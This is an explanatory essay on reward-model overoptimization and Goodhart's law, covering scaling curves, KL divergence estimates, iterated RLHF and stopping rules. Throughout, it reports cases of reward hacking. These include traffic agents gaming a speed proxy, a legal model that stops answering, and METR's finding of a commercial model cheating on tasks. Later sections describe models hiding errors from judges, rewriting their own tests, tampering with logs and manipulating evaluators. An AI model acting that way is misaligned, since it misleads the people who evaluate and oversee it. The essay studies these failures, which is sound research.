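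Whether a larger reward model is stricter also depends on the error. The smaller model preferred a post's title to the title repeated twice 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the larger one. With the models in the roles above, a policy that repeated titles could have gained gold reward. The larger model was better at spotting an irrelevant "What should I do?"

In 2022, Anthropic researchers wrote an example that exposed a failure shared by their reward models. Someone asks how a US presidential election works. One reply admits to not knowing, while the other claims to have searched Google and contains subtle errors. The reward models strongly preferred the second reply. The researchers suggested that the models were fooled because they had learned only from text written by language models. A gold reward model that learned from the same kind of text might make the same mistake, which could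 make it easier to satisfy than a careful reader.

Human labels also miss some of what people intend. In an earlier summarization project, labelers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labelers closely, giving them regular feedback and answering their questions in a shared chat room. The researchers themselves agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Much of the disagreement may come from quick reading rather than different ideas of a good summary. A gold reward model trained on single, quick labels learns from judgments that people might revise after discussion.

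Labelers are not always at fault. On news articles, they preferred the first three sentences of an article to its official summary. The researchers reviewed the 20 cases with the strongest preference and concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable. The official summary left out a key point in 13 of these cases and contained information missing from the article in 10.

### Hand-written rewards

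With a hand-written reward, researchers can also write down the gold reward exactly, so there is no uncertainty about the judge. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the video game River Raid. They wrote nine faulty proxies, trained agents of different sizes on each, and scored the agents by the gold reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

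| Task | Proxies | Gold reward fell with size | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| River Raid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One traffic proxy used the average speed of all cars in place of average commute time. The agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. Small agents merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, agents stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. For example, suppose twenty cars travel at 30 meters per second and slow to 28 when another car merges, so that the average speed of all 21 is 28. If the last car stays parked instead, the average is 28.6, which gives a higher proxy reward even though that car's passengers never arrive.

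The insulin proxy counted only medical risk, while the gold reward was based on the patient's expected cost. Larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues found that the larger agents' treatment was more expensive overall, using an average of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Here the gold reward declined without a sudden change in behavior.

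In most cases, the proxy and gold rewards were clearly positively correlated, even for the agents with the lowest gold reward. The correlation was negative only for the proxy based on average speed. A designer who checked the correlation on ordinary behavior would have approved most of these proxies.

Model size was only one way to make an agent more capable. In River Raid, training longer against a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement produced the familiar hump, with the gold reward rising and then falling, although larger agents caused no fall in that task. In the traffic task, letting the agent choose its acceleration more finely lowered the gold reward while the proxy reward hardly changed, so a developer who watched only the proxy would not have noticed the problem.

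Pan and colleagues also tested whether they could detect bad agents without the gold reward, by measuring how far an agent's choices were from those of a smaller, trusted agent. Their three detectors were unreliable because each did well on some tasks but scored below 60% on at least one, where guessing would score 50%.

The abrupt falls look different from the smooth curves of 2022. One possible reason is that a language-model curve averages over many prompts, so a sudden change on one prompt hardly moves it, whereas a traffic agent applies the same trick every time. The horizontal axes also differ, because Pan and colleagues trained a new agent at each size. Their plots therefore compare separate agents rather than stages of one policy's training.

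### A legal model that stopped answering

Researchers can also train language models against a hand-written proxy. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded only case citations, legal jargon and length, not correctness. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1. The gold reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and zero for none.

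During training the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the gold reward stayed close to zero. The gold reward had no hump because it had no initial gain. The formula of Choi and colleagues would predict this, since A is proportional to the correlation between proxy and gold, which Sahoo and Shenk found to be near zero throughout training.

But the flat line is misleading. The table shows results on 320 questions kept out of training. The last two rows follow from the published rates.

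| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, share of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 40.0% | 3.7% |
| Average gold reward | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The model lost nearly all its correct and wrong answers, and the two losses largely canceled out in the gold reward. If accuracy had been the gold reward, the curve would have fallen almost at once. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, out of 476 steps. The shape of an overoptimization curve can therefore depend on how the gold reward treats a missing answer.

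Sahoo and Shenk proved that never answering is the best policy under a proxy like theirs, if the model can write equally long and ornate text with or without an answer. But in their experiment, the model may simply have run out of space before answering. The instructions asked for the answer at the end, and the proxy rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, but the model could write at most 256 tokens, which is fewer than 308 words. Rerunning the trained model with a higher token limit would show whether it had learned to avoid answering. The study also used a single training run and one set of weights for the proxy.

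### Cheating by recent models

Deciding how to score a failure is also a problem in tests of recent commercial models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In a June 2026 post, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR does not consider these figures robust.

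The estimate is higher when cheated attempts count as successes than when they count as failures, and the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. One can think of the lenient score as a proxy reward and the strict score as a gold reward.

This gap doesn't show that the gold reward has fallen. A model may cheat more than its predecessor and also complete more tasks honestly, in which case both scores rise while the gap widens. METR's figures describe one finished model, but detecting a hump in the gold reward would require several versions of the same model, optimized to different degrees against the same proxy, and the KL divergence of each from a common base policy.

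The test score is also not the reward that OpenAI used in training. Commercial models are trained on many kinds of task, so no single proxy can go on the graph. The strict score counts only the cheating that evaluators notice. A model that hid its cheating, an example of adversarial Goodhart, would raise it too.

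## What the fitted curves predict and where they fail

A fitted formula is useful for planning only if it also predicts new data. The best-of-n formula passed one such test in 2022. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Neither formula describes the proxy reward well or predicts what will happen on a single prompt.

### The test at n = 60,000

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula in 2022 using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran a new experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. In their plot, a dotted line marks the end of the fitting data, and the fitted curve continues past it through measurements they had not used to choose the formula. They judged the predictions accurate but did not quantify the error, so readers have to judge the match by eye.

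In this test, the number of answers grew 60-fold but d grew by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. That increase is still enough to distinguish rival curves. For example, the invented parabola with α = 0.9 and β = 0.3 predicts a gold reward of −0.15 at n = 60,000, while a logarithmic curve that agrees with it at n = 25 and n = 1,000 predicts +0.06. If the gold reward had stopped falling at n = 1,000, it would have ended 0.57 above the parabola. The logarithmic curve would also have missed by 0.12 at n = 4, so the earlier data already gave some reason to reject it.

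The position of the last points on the horizontal axis is less certain. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling assumes that the same answer rarely comes up twice. At n = 60,000, the error bound proved by Beirami and colleagues stays below 0.1 nats only if no answer has a probability above about one in 70 billion. Long answers meet this condition, but short ones like "A sponge" don't. If the highest-scoring answer to some prompt has a probability of one in 1,000, the KL divergence on that prompt cannot exceed 6.9 nats, but the formula gives 10.0. This doesn't affect the prediction, because d is calculated from n alone. The test shows that results up to n = 1,000 predict the gold reward at n = 60,000, whatever the true distance is.

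Later replications stopped at smaller n. Gao and colleagues also saw visually similar results in the WebGPT setting but did not publish those curves.

### The reinforcement learning formula and its rivals

The extrapolation test for reinforcement learning was weaker because Gao and colleagues had already seen all the data. They had also rejected some alternative formulas for extrapolating badly, so a formula that failed the test would not have appeared in the paper.

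They described two of the rejected alternatives in an appendix:

d(α − β log(1 + d))

d(α − βd^γ)

Both alternative formulas have a finite slope at zero, unlike the one used in the paper. The first extrapolated much worse, and replacing its 1 with a fitted number would have added a third coefficient. The second already has a third coefficient, γ, which was small in the best fits.

For small γ, d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d, and the second formula becomes approximately

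d((α − β) − βγ log d)

which has the same form as the formula they kept. With γ = 1, it is the best-of-n parabola. The two 2022 formulas are therefore special cases of one family, and the reinforcement learning data favored the logarithmic end. This is better evidence for the logarithm than the extrapolation test, though it comes from one set of experiments. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found that a parabola fitted direct preference methods about as well.

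The infinite slope at zero is a minor flaw when describing a single training run. If gold rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, the gain can't exceed 1.41 per unit of d. With the invented coefficients α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the formula breaks this limit only when d is below 0.066, which is a KL divergence of about 0.004 nats. The flaw matters more when a run is divided into many short rounds.

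### Predicted peaks for other reward-model sizes

The coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, so Gao and colleagues could use the trends to predict the peak gold reward for a given size. They did not report testing these predictions by leaving out one size and predicting its curve from the others, so the predicted peaks mainly show that the fits are consistent with one another.

For reinforcement learning, such predictions would be sensitive to small errors in β. Suppose α is 0.6 and the trend gives β = 0.267 for a new proxy. The predicted peak is at 12.2 nats with a height of 0.93. If the true β is 10% lower, the peak is at 20.1 nats with a height of 1.08. The 10% error in β changes the KL divergence at the peak by 65% but the height by only 16%. For best-of-n sampling, the same error would change the KL divergence by 23% and the height by 11%.

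The size trend can't continue forever either. If β fell from 0.4 at 3 million parameters to 0.2 at 3 billion and kept falling at the same rate per tenfold increase, it would reach zero at 3 trillion, where the formula would predict that no amount of optimization could do harm.

### The proxy reward and single prompts

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that none of the formulas they tried reliably predicted the proxy reward. They also saw occasional outliers among proxy models that were very small or trained on very little data.

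The 2022 best-of-n curves for proxy reward bent slightly downward as d increased, which suggests that very high scores were rarer than under a normal distribution. If the scores were normally distributed, the best of n answers would score 1.29 standard deviations above the mean per unit of d at n = 4 and 1.35 at n = 60,000, so the curve would bend slightly upward. In the riddle about something full of holes, for example, the best proxy reward rose only from 0.90 to 0.95 between n = 100 and n = 30,000. There is still no tested formula for the gap between the proxy and gold rewards.

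The riddle's gold reward, which fell and then recovered, also shows how far a single prompt can depart from the average. Some of this is luck, since there was only one selected answer for each n. But prompts can also have different curves, and averaging hides the differences. The average of several parabolas is itself a parabola, with the average α and the average β. In an invented case, half of the prompts follow one parabola and half follow another:

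| Prompts | α | β | Gold reward at d = 1.5 | Distance of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.575 | 6.0 |
| Second half | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.225 | 0.6 |
| Average of both | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.675 | 1.5 |

If a developer stops optimizing at the peak of the average curve, d = 1.5, half of the prompts get worse answers than the base policy gave. Those prompts were already past their peak at n = 3. A curve can fit the average well even when this happens.

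### Why KL values don't carry over

KL divergence ranks runs sensibly within one method but not between methods, since reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues pointed out that a small, targeted change can also alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks about a drug dose, and the base policy gives a dangerous answer to such prompts one time in 1,000. A policy that always gives the dangerous answer and is otherwise unchanged has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats on those prompts, but only 0.007 nats averaged over all prompts.

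Papers also estimate KL divergence in different ways. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) explains that no one can calculate it exactly for two arbitrary language models. The simplest estimate averages the log ratio ℓ = log(π/π_base) over answers sampled from the optimized policy. This estimate is correct on average, but it is noisy and can be negative, even though KL divergence never is.

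In 2023, Coste and colleagues avoided negative KL estimates in their PPO runs by averaging ℓ²/2. John Schulman, who worked on the 2022 curves, had explained this method in a 2020 blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence*. He called it a good but biased estimator and showed how to remove the bias while keeping the noise low.

A short calculation shows where the bias comes from. The average of π_base/π over answers from the optimized policy is one, because the base policy's probabilities add up to one. Since π_base/π = e^(−ℓ), expanding the exponential gives

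1 − E[ℓ] + E[ℓ²]/2 − … = 1

If the log ratio ℓ is always small, the later terms in the expansion of e^(−ℓ) are negligible and E[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ²]/2. When the policies are far apart, the later terms matter. A long answer's log ratio is a sum over many tokens, so it may be roughly normal. If it is exactly normal, its variance must be twice its mean, because e^(−ℓ) averages one. The estimate E[ℓ²]/2 then equals K + K²/2, where K is the true KL divergence.

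| True KL divergence (nats) | Average of ℓ²/2 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 60 |
| 16.4 | 150 |

The PPO curves that Coste and colleagues plotted up to 150 may therefore cover a true range of only about 16 nats. The conversion is rough, but it shows why a reader can't place their PPO peaks on the 2022 axis. Some papers also report KL divergence per token. Kruzhilov measured 0.83 nats per token in 2026, which would come to 83 nats for a 100-token answer.

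The 2025 work on estimation reduces the noise, but even an exact KL divergence would leave out much of what readers notice, because two policies with the same value can write very differently. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports large differences in answer length that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect. It also warns that if training penalizes an estimate, the optimizer may exploit the estimate's errors. Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because it needs no estimate.

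### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Developers often collect new comparisons during optimization and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used the reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. A round then covers d/k, and by the formula its gain is

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

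Adding up k such gains, and writing log(d/k) as log d − log k, gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining adds a bonus of βd log k but doesn't change the α term, so by this formula it can't recover the early loss from selecting noise.

The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. It also assumes that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k leave the policy at distance d from the base policy. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on the fact that KL divergence grows roughly quadratically during training, which makes d roughly proportional to the number of steps.

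In the formulas for the peak, retraining replaces α with α + β log k. This multiplies both the distance and the height of the peak by k. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3:

| Rounds | Gold reward at d = 2.72 | Distance of the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 2.72 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 5.44 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 10.9 | 3.26 |

Gao and colleagues expected the formula for these gains to fail beyond some number of rounds, when each round becomes too short, but they didn't know what that number was. The square-root bound gives a rough limit. At d = 2.72, more than 41 rounds would make each one shorter than 0.066, where the formula predicts a larger gain than any policy can achieve if gold rewards are normal. The predicted gain from adding rounds is unlimited because the formula's slope is infinite at zero. If the parabola were used instead, k rounds would give d(α − βd/k),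 which never exceeds αd.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment with four rounds of retraining. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold reward model labeled them, and a new proxy learned from the labels. The researchers then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very small KL penalty. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the main proxies had 70 million.

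The results depended on where each round started. When each round started from the base policy, the gold reward improved from round to round and the gap between proxy and gold narrowed, though the gains flattened after the third round. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a mixture of the old and new parameters gave steady improvement, but it didn't match a full restart or fix the worst runs.

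The formula describes a policy that continues from round to round, an approach that failed when the researchers tried it. But they had run the first round far past its peak, and the formula also predicts losses when rounds are too long. Long optimization had also made the policy's answers less varied, so later rounds had less variety to learn from. The researchers suggested stopping earlier if the policy doesn't restart each round. A fair test would stop each round near its peak and then continue with the same policy.

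The experiment casts doubt on the assumption that the coefficients are constant. The proxies matched the gold reward model more closely in later rounds, so β probably fell. Keeping all the earlier comparisons worked best, partly because the fourth proxy learned from four times as much data as the first. Training on only the newest comparisons also improved on the first round, so fresh data helped even without a larger data set. The researchers did not estimate α or β, and the log k term remains untested.

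The paper's appendix uses a theorem about predictions that change what they predict to explain why repeatedly retraining the reward model may not converge. The theorem guarantees convergence to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO generally doesn't satisfy this condition, because a small change in the reward can produce a very different policy.

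### Why the curves give no warning during training

In a real training run, a developer can track the proxy reward, the training loss and an estimate of the KL divergence, but not the gold reward. To fit α and β, the developer needs gold rewards at several KL distances. Coefficients from another run may not apply, because they depend on that run's proxy, data and units. If human judges supply the gold rewards, the developer has to collect their ratings during training, and the ratings fall only after the policy has passed the peak.

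The training loss doesn't help detect overoptimization either. *EvalStop* (2026) tests rules for stopping runs on shared computing clusters, using workloads in which the researchers set the share of runs that overoptimize. The loss falls in both healthy and overoptimized runs. A rule that stopped runs once the loss leveled off was right in only about 52% of those stops. A rule that stopped every run was right 57% of the time, because about 60% of the runs overoptimized. The proposed method, which uses outside evaluations, was at least 24 percentage points more precise than either rule, even with noisy evaluations. But when it evaluated runs only at intervals of 30% of their length, the time saved was less than 1%.

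A developer can find the peak for best-of-n sampling with one round of ratings. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents an algorithm that calculates the best n from proxy and true reward scores for a set of prompts and answers. But reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy, so old ratings gradually stop applying to its answers.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this worked better than an ordinary reward model, with or without a KL penalty. GPT-4 both judged the results and identified the cases of hacking, so the evidence depends heavily on one judge. Developers may be able to use such a detector to decide when to stop without estimating α or β.

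The 2022 formulas suggest how precise the stopping point must be. If x is the distance (the square root of the KL divergence) divided by its value at the peak, the share of the peak's gain that remains is 1 − (x − 1)² for best-of-n sampling and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning. At twice the peak's KL divergence, x is 1.41, and 83% of the gain remains under best-of-n sampling and 92% under reinforcement learning. At four times the peak's KL divergence, none remains under best-of-n sampling and 61% remains under reinforcement learning. A few well-spaced human evaluations could therefore be enough to choose a stopping point if the curve is smooth.

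### Models that can manipulate the proxy

Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, but warned that stronger models might suddenly start to.

The first part of this caveat is out of date. Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey describes models that hide errors from a judge, and agents that rewrite the tests used to score them or tamper with logs. It groups such behavior by what the model exploits. At the simplest level, a model exaggerates features that tend to earn high scores, such as length. It may also find shortcuts that earn the same score as honest work, such as an invented proof that looks valid to the scorer. Beyond that, it may manipulate the judge or change the environment where the judging takes place.

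The 2022 experiment could measure only some of these, because its proxies stayed fixed during optimization. An agent that edits its own tests changes the proxy during training, so coefficients fitted before the edit may not apply afterward.

It is unclear whether manipulation would break the curves in the way Gao and colleagues feared, because no one has fitted them to a run in which it occurred. Recent experiments produced smooth curves, but they used small policies, so they are only weak evidence against the worry. In 2022, Pan and colleagues saw abrupt falls in true reward in simulated tasks, even though their agents were simple and had no judge to deceive.

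Wang and colleagues also argue that a model trained on harmless-looking shortcuts can learn to treat its evaluator as separate from the task and carry that strategy over to other tasks. If so, a model could start a training run by writing longer answers and end it by manipulating the evaluator. Coefficients fitted to the early part of the run would not predict this change.

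## From saying to measurement: what was kept and what was lost

Goodhart wrote about authorities who rely on a regularity and people who change their behavior in response. The 2022 experiment had no such people, only a language model, a frozen proxy and a frozen judge. Whether its curves measure Goodhart's law depends on how well three quantities represent the terms of the saying. OpenAI had already proposed two of them in April 2022, the average true objective as a measure of success and KL divergence as a measure of the amount of optimization. Gao and colleagues then substituted the gold reward for the true objective.

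| Goodhart, 1975 | Strathern, 1997 | Gao and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| "observed statistical regularity" | "a measure" | Proxy reward, from a fixed reward model |
| "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" | "becomes a target" | KL divergence from the base policy |
| "will tend to collapse" | "ceases to be a good measure" | Gold reward stops rising and then falls |

### A regularity, a measure and a proxy

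Davies, in the essay *goodhart as epistemologist*, argues that the law lost a lot when "regularity" became "measure". A regularity connects two things, which in Goodhart's case were the money supply and the state of the economy. A measure can be a single number, and some numbers remain good measures however hard people pursue them. For example, a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and a health agency that wants to eliminate smallpox can target the number of infections. Davies concludes that people should target the thing they care about, even when something related to it is easier to measure.

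Strathern's sentence doesn't name the goal that a measure stands for. Gao and colleagues recorded both the proxy reward and the gold reward it stands for, so the gap between them can be measured. Strathern's sentence also doesn't distinguish better measures from worse ones. When Gao and colleagues improved the proxy by giving it more parameters or training it on more comparisons, the gold reward peaked at a higher value and after more optimization.

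The 2022 experiment did not keep the historical origin of Goodhart's regularity. According to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018), Goodhart and a colleague, Crockett, asked in 1970 whether changes in money came before changes in output and prices, and their first results suggested quite a stable relationship. That relationship came from the decisions of a whole population, and an economist could not be sure what kept it stable. In the experiment, the gold reward model produced every label that the proxy learned from, so the relationship between the two existed by design.

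### Pressure without anyone to feel it

A number becomes a target at a single moment, when somebody decides to use it. Optimization pressure measured by KL divergence is continuous, so researchers can ask how much of it a proxy can take before further optimization does harm. In the 2022 experiments, optimizing any proxy that had learned something useful helped at first, which Strathern's sentence doesn't allow for.

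KL divergence does not capture the decision to use a measure as a target, or how people who know about that decision respond. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person text on a central-banking blog that appears to be by Goodhart, adds that authorities often want to show that they have met their own targets. To do so, they may change their behavior or overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate, and then claim success. A developer would be doing something similar by releasing a model because its proxy reward is high, without ever paying for human ratings that might show the model is worse than that reward suggests. The KL divergence would be the same whether or not the developer paid for those ratings.

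### When a measure stops being good

"Ceases to be a good measure" can mean several things on the fitted curves. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* counts a failure as soon as the goal improves less than the old statistical relation predicted. Failure could instead begin when a higher proxy reward no longer brings a higher gold reward, or when the optimized answers are no better than the base policy's.

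These definitions can put the failure at very different points. The table uses the invented coefficients from earlier for best-of-n sampling, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, and an assumed rise in proxy reward of 1.2 per unit of d.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Extra gold per extra point of proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.600 | 0.25 |
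| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.80 | 0.675 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 0.600 | −0.25 |
| 3.0 | 9.00 | 3.60 | 0 | −0.75 |

The gold reward falls short of the proxy reward from the first step, peaks at 2.25 nats and returns to the base policy's level at 9 nats. People who agree on these data could still place the failure at 0, 2.25 or 9 nats, depending on how they define failure.

Whether noise counts as a failure also depends on the definition. With normally distributed noise, the gold reward rises less than the proxy but never falls, which is a failure only under the loosest definition. Noise with a heavy enough tail can also count under stricter definitions, because it makes further optimization useless or even harmful in the results that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews.

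The gold reward also raises the problem psychologists call construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure when nobody can observe that ability directly. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the idea to AI benchmarks. A benchmark is valid only while its scores correlate with the capability it was designed to detect, and once developers tune their models to it, the scores increasingly measure the tuning. The 2022 curves show this happening to the proxy, but the experiment was designed on the assumption that the gold reward is valid.

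Gao and colleagues acknowledged this as their main limitation in 2022, and gave the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold reward model trained on those judgments would give the fake grasp a high score, and the gold curve would keep rising.

### One effect or two

Some economists explain Goodhart's law with examples in which nobody games a number. A teaching note from Lancaster University imagines policymakers who try to slow population growth by restricting the sale of wedding rings. Couples marry without rings, and people who don't marry also have children. The correlation between ring sales and births breaks down because rings never caused births. A language model that pads its answers because good answers tend to be long fails for the same reason.

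John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that such failures are a risk in any system that pursues goals. The University of Bonn (2023), announcing the article, gave the example of rat catchers who received a reward for each tail. Soon people saw rats without tails in the streets, presumably left alive to breed. John, Caldwell and colleagues see one principle in all their cases, which is that using a proxy creates a pressure that pushes it away from the goal, though not necessarily until it is useless. A curve with a peak fits that description well.

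Goodhart's own work on machine learning also gives some support to the view that the effect is the same. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, study a prediction formula fitted to honest data, which people later face and manipulate at a cost. In a simple version, the formula multiplies each of a person's characteristics by a slope b_j and adds up the results. The person gains one unit for each point of predicted score, and shifting a characteristic by m costs c·m²/2. The best shift is b_j/c, so the score rises by

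(b_1² + b_2² + …) / c

With c = 1 and slopes of 0.5 and 2, the score rises by 4.25 points, and 4 of them come from the characteristic with the larger slope. Hennessy and Goodhart also found that the rise depends on the sum of squared slopes when costs are quadratic. Their result is a reason to use ridge regression, a standard technique that penalizes this sum.

A language model trained under a KL penalty is in much the same position as the people in this comparison. It is rewarded for a higher proxy score, minus a penalty that, near the base policy, grows with the square of the change. The proxy was also trained on answers that nobody had yet optimized against it. The simple version has no hump, however, because if manipulation leaves a person's real quality unchanged, the score overstates that quality by a growing amount but the quality never declines.

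The case for two effects rests on the fact that both reward models were frozen in the 2022 experiments, so every possible answer kept the same proxy reward and the same gold reward. Optimization changed only which answers turned up. If Gao and colleagues had gone back to sampling from the base policy, the proxy would have predicted the gold reward as well as it did before optimization. Goodhart's regularity, however, arose from people's behavior, so the relation itself could change, and dropping the target might not restore it.

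The curves therefore measure how much is lost by searching for the weak spots of a fixed score. This can fairly be called Goodhart's law, since Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants include failures that don't depend on anyone reacting. But a coding agent that rewrites its own tests, and so changes the relation between score and goal, is closer to Goodhart's 1975 remark than anything in the 2022 data.

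### What would have counted against the saying

The claim that a regularity "will tend to collapse" under pressure can survive an exception. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* quotes a 1984 version that ends "that regularity will collapse", which a single exception would refute. Neither version includes a threshold for how much pressure is enough, so a defender can always reply that the pressure was too low.

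The fitted formulas are easier to refute than the saying. The 2022 data could have given β = 0, with the gold reward rising in a straight line up to n = 60,000. The gold reward could have peaked no later with larger proxies than with small ones, which would have suggested that the proxy's flaws had little to do with the fall. The gold reward could also fall when the optimizer uses it directly, which would mean that optimization does damage even without a bad measure.

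*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports an experiment with a control for the last possibility. The gold reward came from executing the answers, not from a learned model. When a learned verifier was used to choose among N answers, the gold reward peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, while the verifier's own score kept rising. When the answers were chosen by execution instead, the gold reward rose throughout, to 0.83. The fall was therefore caused by the verifier's errors, not by drawing more answers. The steady rise under execution doesn't contradict the saying, because the proxy and the goal were identical, as with the thermostat.

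The paper presents the fall as a reproduction of the 2022 result, but the fall matches the 2022 formula only in direction. For a best-of-n curve that peaks at N = 512, that formula, a parabola, predicts that about 98% of the gain remains at N = 2,048. The actual fall was much steeper, unless the peak was barely above 0.10.

Several studies have found a gold reward, or a substitute for it, that did not fall in the range they tested.

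| Study | Limit of optimization | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2022, River Raid | Largest networks trained | No fall with network size |
| Coste and colleagues, 2023, cautious ensembles | Best of 12,500 answers | No fall |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2024, largest IPO model | One pass through the data | Little or no fall in win rate |
| Karwowski and colleagues, 2024, small decision problems | Best possible policy for the proxy | No rise and fall in 80.7% of cases |

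In the first three, more pressure might have produced a fall. River Raid agents declined when they trained for longer, and the cautious ensembles overoptimized under PPO without a KL penalty. The fourth is harder to explain this way, because the agents could not optimize any further. The true reward could have fallen from the first step in some of those cases, but this should be uncommon, since each proxy was partly made of the true reward. As a universal law, the saying is probably false in these environments. The personal blog post *Goodhart's Law Is Now an AI Agent Problem* (2026) cites the other 19.3% to illustrate a "predictable pattern" of proxy failure, without mentioning how often the pattern was absent.

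*Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) tested an automatic optimizer on the harness of AI agents, meaning the software around the model. The agents worked in WebShop, a simulated online store whose reward the researchers considered relatively easy to game. The optimizer found no change worth accepting, which the researchers offer as a constructive counterpoint to worries about overoptimization. But the result is consistent with the 2022 curves, which would not predict a fall here because an optimizer that changes nothing applies no pressure.

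### How later work cites the curves

Wang and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that Gao and colleagues' 2022 result "proves Goodhart's law". Gao and colleagues made a weaker claim, that too much optimization can hurt performance "in accordance with Goodhart's law". They wrote that others had often observed this effect without measuring it carefully, so they took its existence as given and set out to measure its size. Their data come from one family of models and two methods of optimization, which is too little to prove a law about measures in general. Wang and colleagues also define reward hacking as a shift towards answers that raise the proxy and degrade the true objective. A run that improves both falls outside that definition, so it can't count against their theory.

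Two other recent citations are more careful. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, a paper on human control of AI, notes that the "ground truth" of the 2022 study was itself a fixed reward model standing in for human labels, and that any inference to deployed systems inherits this weakness. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loss of performance under "a stronger or gold-standard reward model". In its diagram caption, true preference "saturates or decreases", a description that also fits a proxy with ordinary noise. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* is less careful, citing the 2022 paper for the claim that a strong enough optimizer eventually games any fixed model of correctness. The paper's curves stop at a finite distance and support neither "any" nor "eventually".

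A lecture on over-optimization from the RLHF Book describes it as a measurement problem rather than a generalization problem, because the policy does improve on the proxy reward, even on held-out data. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in true reward mostly to the reward model's failure to generalize to unfamiliar answers. Both descriptions can be correct, since the first concerns the policy and the second concerns the reward model. The 2022 paper also treats ordinary overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the goal is performance beyond that sample.

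The most severe follow-up tests of the claim removed a supposed cause of the fall. Rafailov and colleagues did this in 2024 with direct preference methods, and the execution experiment did it in 2026 by removing the learned judge. Replications that use a different gold reward model check only whether the shape recurs. Studies of remedies mostly take the fall as given and test ways to delay it, though they can still find that it doesn't appear, as Coste and colleagues did.

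Some work builds the effect into its instruments. Sahoo and Shenk propose a monitoring metric, the regret gap, "in the spirit of" the 2022 curve:

regret gap = gain in proxy reward − a × gain in true reward

They estimate the constant a from the first tenth of training, assuming the two rewards move together then. If the smoothed scores behind the estimate were as unrelated as the two rewards in their legal experiment, a would be close to zero and the true reward would drop out of the formula. The regret gap would then equal the rise in the proxy reward, about 2.2 points, even if the model's legal answers had improved.
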